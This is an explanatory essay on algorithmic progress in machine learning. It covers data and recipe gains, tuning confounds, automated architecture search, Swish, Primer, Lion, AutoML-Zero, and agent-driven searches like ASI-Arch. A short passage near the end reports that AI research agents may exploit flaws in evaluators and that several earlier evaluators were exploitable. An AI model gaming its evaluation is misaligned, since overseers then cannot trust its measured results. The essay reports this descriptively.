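Training data is hard to compare by loss, because a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. An experiment published in September 2026 instead scored models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a trained classifier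 had filtered for usefulness.

They trained combinations of old and new at several budgets, up to 10¹⁹ operations. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and replacing the model recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. On a log scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the combined gain. The baseline was already a transformer, so the figure for model recipes excludes the largest architectural step, the transformer itself. The two experiments therefore agree better than they seem to, since both found only modest gains from later changes to the transformer.

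The researchers describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explained 88 percent of the variation in test scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap. The joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44-fold.

They also warn that the result may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, but a large one can learn from almost any useful text, and filtering too strictly would leave it with too little. The choice of tests matters too. The Pile, one of the collections, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because its legal opinions, patents and computer code help little with everyday multiple-choice questions. Earlier comparisons cited by Gundlach and colleagues found most older web collections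 within about a factor of three of each other.

Their most important caveat is that saving compute was probably not the main purpose of the model changes. As models grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out, and training across thousands of chips becomes unstable. Much research on model design aimed to solve these problems. A change that makes a training run of 10²⁵ operations possible may save no compute at 10¹⁹, and this experiment would then have shown no benefit from it.

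Most of the work on data looks like engineering iteration. A team can filter the same web pages in several ways, train a small model on each version, and keep the filter that scores best. No single filtering method is as famous as the transformer, but the accumulated changes to data over these six years seem to have improved performance more than changes to the model did, at least at small scale.

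### Old methods with better settings

Papers that introduce a new method usually compare it with an older one, and authors have more reason to tune their own method carefully than the older one. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from the tuning. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested this by tuning old and new recurrent networks in the same way. An automatic tuner chose settings such as step size and dropout rate, and needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

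The table gives the perplexity of networks with about 25 million parameters on a standard collection of newspaper text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Network | Earlier published perplexity | After equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, from 1997 | 69.0 | 58.3 |
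| Recurrent highway network, from 2016 | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| A cell that a search program designed in 2016 | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first. Melis and colleagues considered a difference of 1.0 reliable, so the change in ranking wasn't noise. The LSTM won by more on a second collection, and all the networks were close on a third. The same summer, another group reported a similar result in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), where a plain LSTM beat the best published results on two collections.

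The tuned LSTM added a recent form of dropout to the 1997 design and shared one table of word vectors between input and output. Sharing the table lowered perplexity by about 5 points by itself. Both techniques worked for any recurrent network, so the newer networks' apparent advantage over the LSTM had mostly come from how people trained them. A systematic search over settings improved the LSTM more than changes in architecture had improved the newer networks.

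Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on this tuned version. The transformer still beat it by a wide margin, which suggests that the transformer's lead, unlike the highway network's, didn't depend on a poorly tuned baseline.

Attention's advantage in computer vision was less secure. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports an experiment on a ResNet, a convolutional network from 2015 that had lost ground to transformers adapted for images. The experimenters first retrained it with the techniques then used for those transformers, which improved it a great deal. They then changed its design one step at a time, without ever adding attention. The finished network could outperform the Swin Transformer, a leading rival, at a similar amount of computation, so attention was evidently not the reason for the transformer's lead on these tasks. The Swin Transformer's design still seems to have been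 useful, since most of the changes were copied from it.

In the best-known test of changes to the transformer itself, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 proposed variants in one software library. They deliberately kept the settings fixed, reasoning that a really useful change should not need special settings. Most variants brought no meaningful improvement. The ones that helped were mainly minor changes, such as new activation functions, or made the model larger or slower, or came from the library the group was using.

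Testing every variant with the same settings puts new ones at a disadvantage, because those settings suit the original transformer. To address this, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only 2 beat its first result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and the six who replied all confirmed that it was correct.

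The pattern held for newer proposals and larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 later changes (20 by their count, which includes the unmodified baseline) in models with 1.2 billion parameters. With 19 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5 percent test by luck, so they used a stricter threshold. By that threshold, two changes were better than the baseline and five were worse. One of the two improvements failed to train with 3 billion parameters. The other raised average test accuracy from 48.3 to 49.2 percent. Even that result is somewhat uncertain, because they estimated the noise from only three baseline runs and didn't tune the methods individually.

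Zhao and colleagues also found that loss can be a poor measure of a model's performance. When they replaced the softmax in attention with a simpler function, the loss rose by only 2.4 percent, but accuracy on the tests fell by 16 points. A compute-equivalent gain calculated from loss alone would not have reflected most of that drop.

Optimizers are the rules that turn slopes into changes to the weights, and their measured advantages depend on both tuning and scale. AdamW has been the standard for years, although many papers have reported alternatives that train models 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten of these alternatives, tuning every one, and found that several earlier papers had run AdamW with settings copied from GPT-3. For a small model, correcting just the step size made AdamW up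 to twice as fast, a gain as large as the entire advantage reported for most of the alternatives.

The best alternatives were still about 1.4 times faster than a well-tuned AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. An innovation's advantage can evidently shrink with scale as well as grow. A speedup of 1.1 is still worth having on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. Wen and colleagues also caution that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in training, when the step size shrinks, so a researcher who compares them too early might pick the wrong one.

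### Five categories and a larger estimate

In a 2025 essay, Amodei estimated algorithmic progress at "maybe ~4x/year". He wrote that leading companies regularly find improvements, many of about 1.2-fold, some of about 2-fold and, very occasionally, one of about 10-fold. A four-fold gain each year is hard to reconcile with the small gains in the experiments described so far.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried to account for the difference by sorting progress into five categories.

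| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The core learning algorithm | Architecture, optimizers, tokenizers | The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, then perhaps 10-fold since 2018 |
| Longer contexts | Forms of attention that need less memory | Very important, but no figure |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | Faster code, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
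| Data | Expert-written text, text from larger models | Large, but hard to measure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't describe | Human feedback, reasoning, images | Not applicable |

The third category has a ceiling because a chip can't do useful work more than 100 percent of the time. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some of this work twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60 percent of their top speed. When the company buys more chips, the connections between them get congested and the figure drops to 40 percent, until its engineers bring it back to 60. The company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60 percent would be counting the same improvement twice.

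As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less, seven years later. Byrnes guessed that cheaper hardware contributed 6-fold, better use of the hardware 2.5-fold, the learning algorithm 5-fold and data 8-fold. Seven months later, the experiment on data and model recipes measured 3.7-fold for model recipes and 12.0-fold for data over nearly the same period. Byrnes's guesses were good, though the tests and training texts were different.

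Byrnes wrote the post quickly and admits to having no experience of training language models. One of the arguments also seems unfair to Amodei. Byrnes points out that 4-fold a year would come to about 16,000-fold over seven years, which seems absurd. But Amodei gave 4-fold as the rate "today" and said progress had probably sped up since 2020, when his team had estimated 1.68-fold a year. Byrnes has considered this reply and still thinks Amodei must believe in a total of at least 3,000-fold.

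Amodei has seen far more large training runs than his critics, and many of his company's improvements are unpublished. Some may also depend on scale, so outsiders with small models couldn't reproduce them even if they knew what they were. But he runs a company that benefits if people think its methods are improving quickly, and he listed no improvements that anyone could check. The post for Epoch AI gives an even higher best guess of about 10-fold a year, including training after pretraining. It gives a plausible range of 2-fold to 50-fold and says the number might change from day to day.

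### What efficiency leaves out

A compute-equivalent gain compares how much compute two methods need to reach the same result, so it works best for innovations that achieve an existing result with less compute. FlashAttention, which computes attention while moving less data in and out of memory, can make training up to three times faster, but it hardly changes the number of operations, so by this measure it is worth almost nothing. The same is true of a method that stops one training run in five from collapsing, unless the measurement includes the compute used in failed runs.

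Changes to what a model does are harder still to measure this way. Human feedback, for example, led raters to prefer the models' answers without making the models better at predicting web text. For reasoning models, Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that the improvement is equivalent to using about 10 times as much pretraining compute. That figure depends on the choice of tests, and it leaves out the much greater compute needed to run a model that writes thousands of words before it answers.

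If an old method levels off at a loss of 4, no amount of compute will bring it to 3, so the gain from a method that reaches 3 is undefined. Gundlach and colleagues mention this as an edge case in their definition, but it may be common among the changes called paradigm shifts. For example, more compute would not turn a chess program that follows experts' rules into a language model.

The measure also needs an agreed test. The 44-fold gain since AlexNet is for reaching AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, so it doesn't include the value of creating ImageNet itself.

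## Automated search for architectures and learning rules, 2015 to 2023

Once researchers agree on a test, a computer can use it to search for better methods by itself. Several groups, most of them at Google, tried this on a large scale between 2015 and 2023. Their experiments come closest in this history to a direct trial of search, because a program generated the candidates and the papers usually state how many it tried.

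### How the loop works

People first define the search space. A program then picks a candidate from it by some rule, trains it briefly, scores it on examples not used in training, and repeats. Finally, the program keeps the candidate with the best score. When the candidates are network designs, researchers call this neural architecture search.

In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) used one of the simplest search spaces. An activation function turns a unit's total input x into its output. The usual one was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which AlexNet had used. The program built alternatives by applying two simple functions to x separately and combining the results. With 25 simple functions, such as x² or sin x, and 10 ways to combine them, there are 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 possibilities, so a computer can try them all. Feeding the result into a second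 block of the same kind gives about 39 million possibilities, and a third block gives about 240 billion.

In a space of that size, the program needs a rule for choosing what to try. The simplest rule is to choose at random, which works well if good candidates are common. If a fraction p of the candidates is good, about 3/p random draws give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That is 300 draws if one candidate in a hundred is good, and three trillion if one in a trillion is.

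Other rules learn from the scores. In reinforcement learning, a second network called the controller writes out each candidate as a series of choices, and training makes the choices behind high scores more likely. An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, copies a good one and changes the copy at random. Gradient-based methods put all the options into one large network, where a connection might compute 0.5 × a convolution + 0.3 × a pooling step + 0.2 × nothing. Gradient descent adjusts these three numbers along with the ordinary weights, and the final design keeps the option with the largest number. This takes one training run instead of the thousands that the other methods take, but people still have to list the options.

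All these searches limit the computation used for training. Ramachandran and colleagues, for example, trained a small image network with each function for only 10,000 steps. Such shortcuts favour candidates that do well early in training and in small models.

### Two sweeps over recurrent networks

In 2015 the LSTM looked like it could be improved. Its memory has three gates. An input gate scales what enters, a forget gate scales what remains from the previous step, and an output gate scales what leaves. Critics called the design ad hoc because nobody had shown that it needed all these parts. *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) used an evolutionary search to look for a better architecture.

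Their program kept a list of the 100 best designs so far. The list began with the LSTM and a simpler relative from 2014, the gated recurrent unit (GRU). The program took a design from the list and changed it at random, for instance by replacing an addition with a multiplication. It then checked whether the new network could repeat a sequence of five letters, and only about 1,000 of the 10,000 designs could. The program trained each of those with about 220 different settings on three tasks: arithmetic, predicting the next character of XML markup, and predicting the next word of newspaper text. A design's score was its worst result relative to the GRU, so it had to do well on all three.

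The three best designs closely resembled the GRU. The table compares one of them, MUT1, with the human-designed networks. The last column gives perplexity (lower is better) for larger language models trained with dropout.

| Network | Arithmetic accuracy | XML accuracy | Perplexity on newspaper text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 89.2% | 42.5% | 81.4 |
| LSTM with a forget-gate bias of 1 | 90.2% | 44.4% | 79.8 |
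| GRU | 89.6% | 46.0% | 91.7 |
| MUT1 | 92.1% | 47.5% | 94.6 |

MUT1 did best on the first two tasks but much worse than the LSTM in the last column. The search had not used dropout, because the larger networks that benefit from it took too much compute to test, so its scores could not have revealed this weakness.

The second row was more useful than any of the new designs. The forget gate of an untrained LSTM starts at about 0.5, so after ten steps only 0.5¹⁰ of a memory remains, or about a thousandth. Adding a bias of 1 to the gate's input raises its starting value to 0.73, which leaves about 4 percent. After trying 230,000 training configurations, Jozefowicz and colleagues gave this adjustment as their main advice and wrote that it was the simple improvement they had set out to discover. The paper that introduced the forget gate had already recommended it fifteen years earlier, in 2000,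 but many practitioners didn't know about it.

The same year, in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) chose eight variations on the LSTM by hand and automated only the search for settings. They tried 200 random settings for the standard LSTM and each variation on each of three tasks, a total of 5,400 runs that took nearly 15 years of processor time. No variation was significantly better than the standard LSTM. Removing either the forget gate or the function that limits the size of the output made it significantly worse on every task. The step size alone accounted for more than two-thirds of the variance in test results. Schmidhuber, one of the LSTM's inventors, was a co-author, but the group tuned every design equally.

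Neither sweep showed that the LSTM was close to the best possible recurrent network. Greff and colleagues changed only one thing at a time, and Jozefowicz and colleagues reported that their search had not moved far from its starting points. *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate* (2018) points out that Greff and colleagues never tried a network with only a forget gate, and describes a network of this kind that is competitive with the full LSTM. In *From Nodes to Networks*, Rawal (2018) evolved units with several memory cells and reported a significant improvement in language modelling.

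### Zoph and Le's controller

Neural architecture search became popular after Zoph and Le (2016) used it to match some of the best human designs in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. For each layer of an image classifier, their controller, a small LSTM, chose a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters from four options each, then chose which earlier layers to connect to it. Zoph and Le trained each resulting network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held out from training. The reward was the cube of this accuracy, and the controller's choices became more likely if the reward was above a running average and less likely if it was below.

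There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible layers, so 15 of them can be stacked in about 10²⁷ ways, not counting the connections. The program trained 12,800 networks. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), Zoph and Le used 800 GPUs for two weeks.

| Image classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| Search over filters and connections | 5.50% |
| Search over filters, connections and strides (how far the filters move at each step) | 6.01% |
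| Search within a layout of three-layer blocks and two pooling layers | 4.47% |
| The same network after people added 40 filters to every layer | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, a comparable human design | 3.74% |
| A later DenseNet | 3.46% |

Widening the search space raised the error, presumably because there was more to explore. The error fell when people imposed more structure, and fell again when they enlarged the network by hand. When Zoph and Le connected every layer to every other in the 15-layer network from the first row, the error rose only from 5.50 to 5.56 percent, so the connections found by the search were hardly better than connecting all the layers.

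They also searched for a recurrent cell for language modelling, trying 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. The best cell had a perplexity of 62.4, compared with the previous record of 66.0, and its first few steps resembled an LSTM's. It performed worse than an ordinary LSTM once Melis and colleagues had tuned both equally.

### Evolved image classifiers

In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017), Real, Moore and colleagues tried to evolve networks with as little human help as possible. They started with 1,000 networks that each had a single layer and no convolutions. A program repeatedly picked two networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, and made a copy of the other with a random change. The change might add or remove a convolution, or add a skip connection, which links one layer directly to a later one. The copy inherited its parent's weights wherever they still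 fitted, so training could continue from one generation to the next.

The best network the program found reached 94.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. A DenseNet reached 96.7 percent, but it was outside the search space. The search space did contain a wide residual network, designed by people and published in 2016, that reached 96.0 percent, but the program did not find it.

The program often added skip connections, but they seldom survived selection. Perhaps the first skip connection improves a shallow network too little for a short test to detect. People used skip connections before they had test scores to support them because they expected the connections to allow deeper networks.

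A year later, *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used a much more restricted space, taken from *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017). In this space, people fix the outline of the network, and the program designs only two small modules, called cells, which repeat throughout it. A cell has five steps. Each step takes two earlier results, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the outputs. This still allows about 3 × 10²⁹ pairs of cells, counting equivalent ones separately.

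The program kept 100 networks and chose the best of 25 random ones as the parent. It then deleted the oldest network, whereas most such programs delete the worst. Real and colleagues argued that this guards against lucky scores. Training is noisy, so a mediocre design sometimes scores well. If the program deleted only the worst networks, that design could stay in the population for a long time and leave many descendants. When every network is soon deleted, a design survives only by scoring well each time the program trains it again.

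Each search trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs over about a week. Real and colleagues then enlarged the best design by hand and trained it on ImageNet. This network, AmoebaNet-A, had 87 million parameters and was 82.8 percent accurate, compared with 81.5 percent for the best human design of similar size in their table. A version with 469 million parameters reached 83.9 percent, then a record. However, they left a strong human design, the squeeze-and-excitation network, out of the table because its results came from a different version of the dataset.

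### Random controls

To see how much a proposal rule contributes, researchers can replace it with random choice and keep everything else the same. Zoph and Le tried this with their language cells and found that the controller did better than random choice. In the 2017 evolution experiment, random selection reached only 87.3 percent accuracy in the same time on the same machines. But it mostly produced tiny networks that trained quickly, so it used about 450 times fewer operations than an average evolutionary run. In the 2018 experiment, evolution and reinforcement learning reached about the same accuracy, and both beat random search.

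Independent tests were less favourable. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search, when it stopped weak candidates early, did at least as well as ENAS, a well-known method based on reinforcement learning. A second version of random search, in which all the candidates shared one set of weights, set a record among automated searches on the newspaper text. Antoine Yang and colleagues then compared eight search methods with designs drawn at random from each method's own search space, and found that many barely beat the average random design. Training tricks and the hand-designed outline of the network mattered more than the operations the search chose.

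Li and Talwalkar's random program still searched, because it generated many candidates and kept the best, so their result reduces the credit due to sophisticated proposal rules but not to search itself. Yang and colleagues used the average candidate as their baseline, rather than the best one, so their result suggests that even selection achieved little. If so, most of the credit belongs to the people who designed the search space.

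Real, Liang and colleagues explain in *AutoML-Zero* (2020) that random choice did so well because researchers had built the earlier search spaces to be full of good solutions. If a tenth of the candidates are good, 30 random draws will probably find one, and a clever search rule can add little. Jeong, Kim and Kim cite several studies in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) in which the range of the search space mattered at least as much as the search algorithm. They add that people still have to build these spaces by hand for each new task.

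### Swish

Some searches looked for a single component that would fit into existing networks. Ramachandran and colleagues' best activation function was

Swish(x) = x × σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The number β can be fixed or learned. With β = 1, Swish turns an input of 3 into 2.86 and an input of −1 into −0.27, while ReLU gives 3 and 0. The two functions are nearly the same for large inputs, but Swish is smooth and dips slightly below zero. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points in one network and 0.6 in another, compared with the 1.3 points gained from a year of human work on one family of image networks.

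The formula wasn't quite new. As Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge, Stefan Elfwing and others had proposed the version with β = 1 for reinforcement learning earlier in 2017. GELU, a function designed by humans in 2016, is very close to Swish with β = 1.4. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) still calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search, which fairly describes how this group found it. The search also helped show that the function worked in many kinds of network.

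In 2020 Shazeer combined Swish with an older idea, using one set of units to scale the output of another, and called the result SwiGLU. He offered no explanation for why it worked so well and jokingly credited divine benevolence. He had tried variations by hand, with no more theory than there was behind the search.

### Primer and Lion

David So and colleagues at Google found the Evolved Transformer (2019) through an evolutionary search that started with copies of the 2017 transformer. It added convolutions and translated somewhat better than the original, especially in small models. In *Primer* (2021), So and colleagues searched a much less restricted space, where the candidates were programs made of basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, with no ready-made attention layer.

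Because about 78 percent of random programs of the transformer's length broke down numerically within five minutes of training, So and colleagues again filled the initial population with transformers. Training 25,000 candidates for a day each would have taken one chip 68 years. They instead trained each candidate for at most seven hours and dropped the weaker half at each of a series of checkpoints, which cut the total to about three years on one chip.

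They named the winning design Primer. It contained many changes, and some were useless or harmful. One multiplied certain values by −1.12 for no benefit. The researchers tested the changes separately and found that two accounted for most of the gain:

- Primer squares the output of each ReLU, so 3 becomes 9 and 0.5 becomes 0.25.
- After computing each word's query, key and value, it blends every number in them with the corresponding numbers for the two preceding words.

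A Primer model with 500 million parameters matched a standard transformer using 4.2 times less compute, and one with 1.9 billion parameters needed a third of the compute. In So and colleagues' experiments, the savings grew with scale. Researchers had studied powers of ReLU before, but So and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence that these functions helped transformers. They noticed afterwards that a squared ReLU is equivalent to a gated function similar to SwiGLU when the gated function's two sets of weights are identical. This partly explains the result, but nobody had used it to predict that squaring would help.

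In 2023 another Google group, which included Real and Le, applied the same approach to optimizers. They started the search from AdamW and simplified the winning program into a rule called Lion. AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, one of the slope and one of its square. Lion stores only the first, which saves about 4 gigabytes of memory for a model with a billion weights, at four bytes per number. It blends the stored average with the current slope and uses only the sign of the result, so blended slopes of 0.001 and 4 lead to steps of the same size. Optimizers that use only the sign of the slope already existed, so Lion was new mainly in how it blends and updates the average.

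### AutoML-Zero

The searches described so far started with neural networks and gradient descent. Real and colleagues removed both for AutoML-Zero. Each candidate was a program with three parts: Setup prepared the memory, Predict computed an answer for one example, and Learn ran after the program received the right answer. The program could use 65 operations of roughly high-school level. The list deliberately excluded derivatives and any concept from machine learning.

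Such a program can still learn. Suppose Predict multiplies the input x by a stored number w, and Learn adds 0.1 × (right answer − prediction) × x to w. If w = 1, x = 2 and the right answer is 6, the prediction is 2 and w becomes 1 + 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 1.8. This is the same step that gradient descent took in the one-parameter model at the start of this history. The search can find this update without representing a slope, because it only has to put a subtraction and some multiplications in the right order.

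Random search works in this space only for the easiest problems. Even for a trivial task, good programs can be as rare as one in a trillion. The software could test up to 10,000 programs a second on one processor core, so three trillion draws would take more than nine years. Evolution, which started from empty programs and made random changes, did far better. When small neural networks with random weights supplied the training answers, evolution produced two-layer networks that learn by backpropagation.

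Real and colleagues then switched to pairs of categories from CIFAR-10. The best evolved programs beat a simple neural network trained by gradient descent, and they contained several techniques that people already used, such as averaging the weights over the course of training. Something like dropout appeared when there was little training data, and the programs began to shrink the step size during training when time was short.

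This is remarkable, given how long people took to apply backpropagation to neural networks. However, besides the operations, the researchers supplied vectors, matrices and random numbers. They also wrote the loop that shows a program one example at a time and then gives it the answer, which already assumes learning from labelled data. Another network generated those answers, so a network with two layers is a natural solution.

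### Which results are still in use

The leading companies publish few details of their designs, so the table relies mainly on open models and software.

| Product | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Forget-gate bias of 1 | The default in the Keras software library, but large language models rarely use LSTMs |
| Searched recurrent cells | No prominent use |
| AmoebaNet | Superseded, though other searched designs, such as later MobileNets, still run on phones |
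| Swish | Very common as part of SwiGLU, for example in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models |
| Evolved Transformer | Google's Meena chatbot used it in 2020, but today's leading open models do not |
| Primer | Nvidia's Nemotron models and Karpathy's nanochat use the squared ReLU; the blending of neighbouring words is rare in ordinary attention layers |
| AutoML-Zero | None, since it was a research demonstration |
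| Lion | Occasional; most large open models use AdamW, and some use a human-designed rival called Muon |

The components that lasted are the ones an engineer can add with a line or two of code. Few people adopted the complete architectures, which were complicated and tied to one kind of task. The search method from the AmoebaNet paper has lasted better than AmoebaNet itself, and Jeong and colleagues still used the method as their default in 2026.

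### Whether search only refined human inventions

Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* that most automated machine learning fits human-designed solutions to new data, whereas algorithm discovery produces new algorithms. A common, harsher view is that the searches from 2015 to 2023 only refined what people had already invented.

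AutoML-Zero is the best evidence that search can do more than refine existing designs, because it starts from an empty program. If evolution can assemble backpropagation from arithmetic, search can produce at least one result that once seemed to need an insight. But people already knew about backpropagation. Primer's squared ReLU was a new and useful choice for transformers, but a small one. None of these searches produced anything that was both new to people and large enough to change how the field worked.

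Defenders of search can reply that it was never tested fairly. The five main evolutionary runs of 2017 used about 4 × 10²⁰ operations in total, and a single training run of GPT-3 used about 750 times as many. Most candidates were tiny networks that classified tiny images. The reply has some merit, because small-scale tests can miss the most important innovations. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for LSTMs and transformers cross at roughly 10¹³ operations. If the curves hold that far below the measured range, which is uncertain, LSTMs perform better below that point, and a search with smaller training runs would reject the transformer.

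More compute would not have helped where the search space left out the answer. Zoph and Le searched for language networks in 2016, the year before the transformer. All their candidates computed each state from the previous one, so the search could not drop recurrence. Their controller used a form of Bahdanau's attention to choose connections between the layers of image networks, but attention wasn't among the parts it could put into a recurrent cell. Someone had to think of attention as a possible replacement for recurrence before a search could test it.

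A wider space solves that problem but is harder to search. Primer's basic operations could be combined to build attention, so in principle a search could have found the transformer from scratch. But when So and colleagues compared starting points in small trials, they found the search infeasible without a strong one, so they started from the transformer. Jeong and colleagues had a similar difficulty in 2026. When they made every operation in a network replaceable, there were about 10⁹⁰ possible designs, so they let the program swap only whole modules.

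Researchers have since used language models to propose the candidates, which lets a search cover almost any program without sampling at random. But it is not yet clear that such searches can find fundamentally new ideas. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,197 trials by language-model agents produced useful combinations of known techniques, but nothing as structurally new as the transformer.

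## Discovery by AI agents and learned algorithms since 2024

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random, and most random changes to a working program break it. A language model can read the whole program, write a change that will probably run, and give a reason for it. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a search algorithm picks earlier candidates to show to the language model, the model writes a new candidate as code, and an evaluator program scores it. DeepMind's FunSearch used this loop to find new mathematical constructions. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, improved the best known results on about a fifth of more than fifty open mathematical problems.

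The search space is now any program the model can write, so nobody has to list the permitted operations beforehand. The model has also trained on much of the research literature, so it doesn't have to find gates or convolutions by chance. This makes workable proposals far more common, though it may bias them towards existing ideas.

As in the earlier architecture searches, clever rules for choosing among past candidates seem to add little. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a comparison in which none of 30 fixed strategies reliably beat a simple baseline on an equal budget. In their own system, the agent that writes the candidates also decides which past attempts to look up and what to try next. This system outperformed earlier frameworks on tasks in GPU programming, biology, algorithm design and mathematics.

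### One cycle of ASI-Arch

The most detailed public example of such a search for network designs is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. It looked for better forms of linear attention, a variant of the transformer's attention that uses a fixed amount of memory. Schmidhuber's fast weights anticipated linear attention.

The starting point was a human design called DeltaNet. Plain linear attention adds each new value to the value already stored under the same key. If the memory returns 3 for a key and the network then stores 5 under that key, the memory will return 8. DeltaNet can add only the difference between the new value and the old one, which is 2, so the memory returns 5. Widrow and Hoff used the same rule to train a single artificial neuron around 1960.

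Each cycle of ASI-Arch begins with a pool of the 50 best designs so far. The program picks one of the top ten to modify and four others as examples. It adds three notes that address weaknesses in earlier results, chosen from a collection of about 150 that summarise some 100 papers on linear attention. A language model then writes the rationale and code for a new design in a single step. Another model compares the rationale with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects near-copies. The program also checks the code for errors, especially any that give the network access to the words it is supposed to predict.

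The program next trains a network of 20 million parameters on a billion tokens. If the run crashes, a debugging agent repairs the code. If the network trains at less than half DeltaNet's speed, a monitor stops the run. The score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = (σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on tests) + judge's rating)/3.

The function σ compresses large improvements and equals 0.5 when there is no improvement. The judge is a language model that rates qualities such as elegance and novelty from 1 to 10. DeltaNet's rating is fixed at 5, which becomes 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. A design exactly as good as DeltaNet therefore scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.44)/3, or 0.48. Finally, a model compares the result with those of closely related designs and records which changes seem to have helped, for use in later cycles.

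The judge's opinion therefore makes up a third of the evaluator. Its influence grew during the search because σ turns further gains on the tests into smaller and smaller gains in score. Xu and colleagues intended this, to encourage more principled designs. The judge's ratings rose steadily, which could mean either that the designs improved or that they came to match what the judge rates highly.

An agent may also exploit mistakes in how its results are measured. ASI-Arch discards any network whose training loss is more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that it has access to the answers it should be predicting. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators from earlier work could be exploited, and had to correct them before comparing systems.

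### What ASI-Arch found

ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the resulting designs beat DeltaNet at the smallest size. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these with 340 million parameters, and 105 set new records in that test. They trained the best five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The table gives average accuracy at the largest size. Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet are human designs.

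| Network | Eight tests used during the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Weakest of the five | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

The best design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, while Mamba2 beat DeltaNet by 0.34. The best design's lead was 1.52 points on the tests that had guided the search, but only 0.25 on the new ones. The five designs gained an average of 0.29 points on the new tests, although one of them lost 0.11. The search therefore seems to have done more than overfit, but the gains that carried over are small and may be within the noise. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the networks' scores ranged from 54 to 63, which alone could move the overall average by 0.65 points.

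The new designs also trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 percent more memory. In the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on 21 to 48 percent more text, which might cancel some or all of the new designs' lead. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a later search that deals with this by giving fewer training tokens to designs that use more resources.

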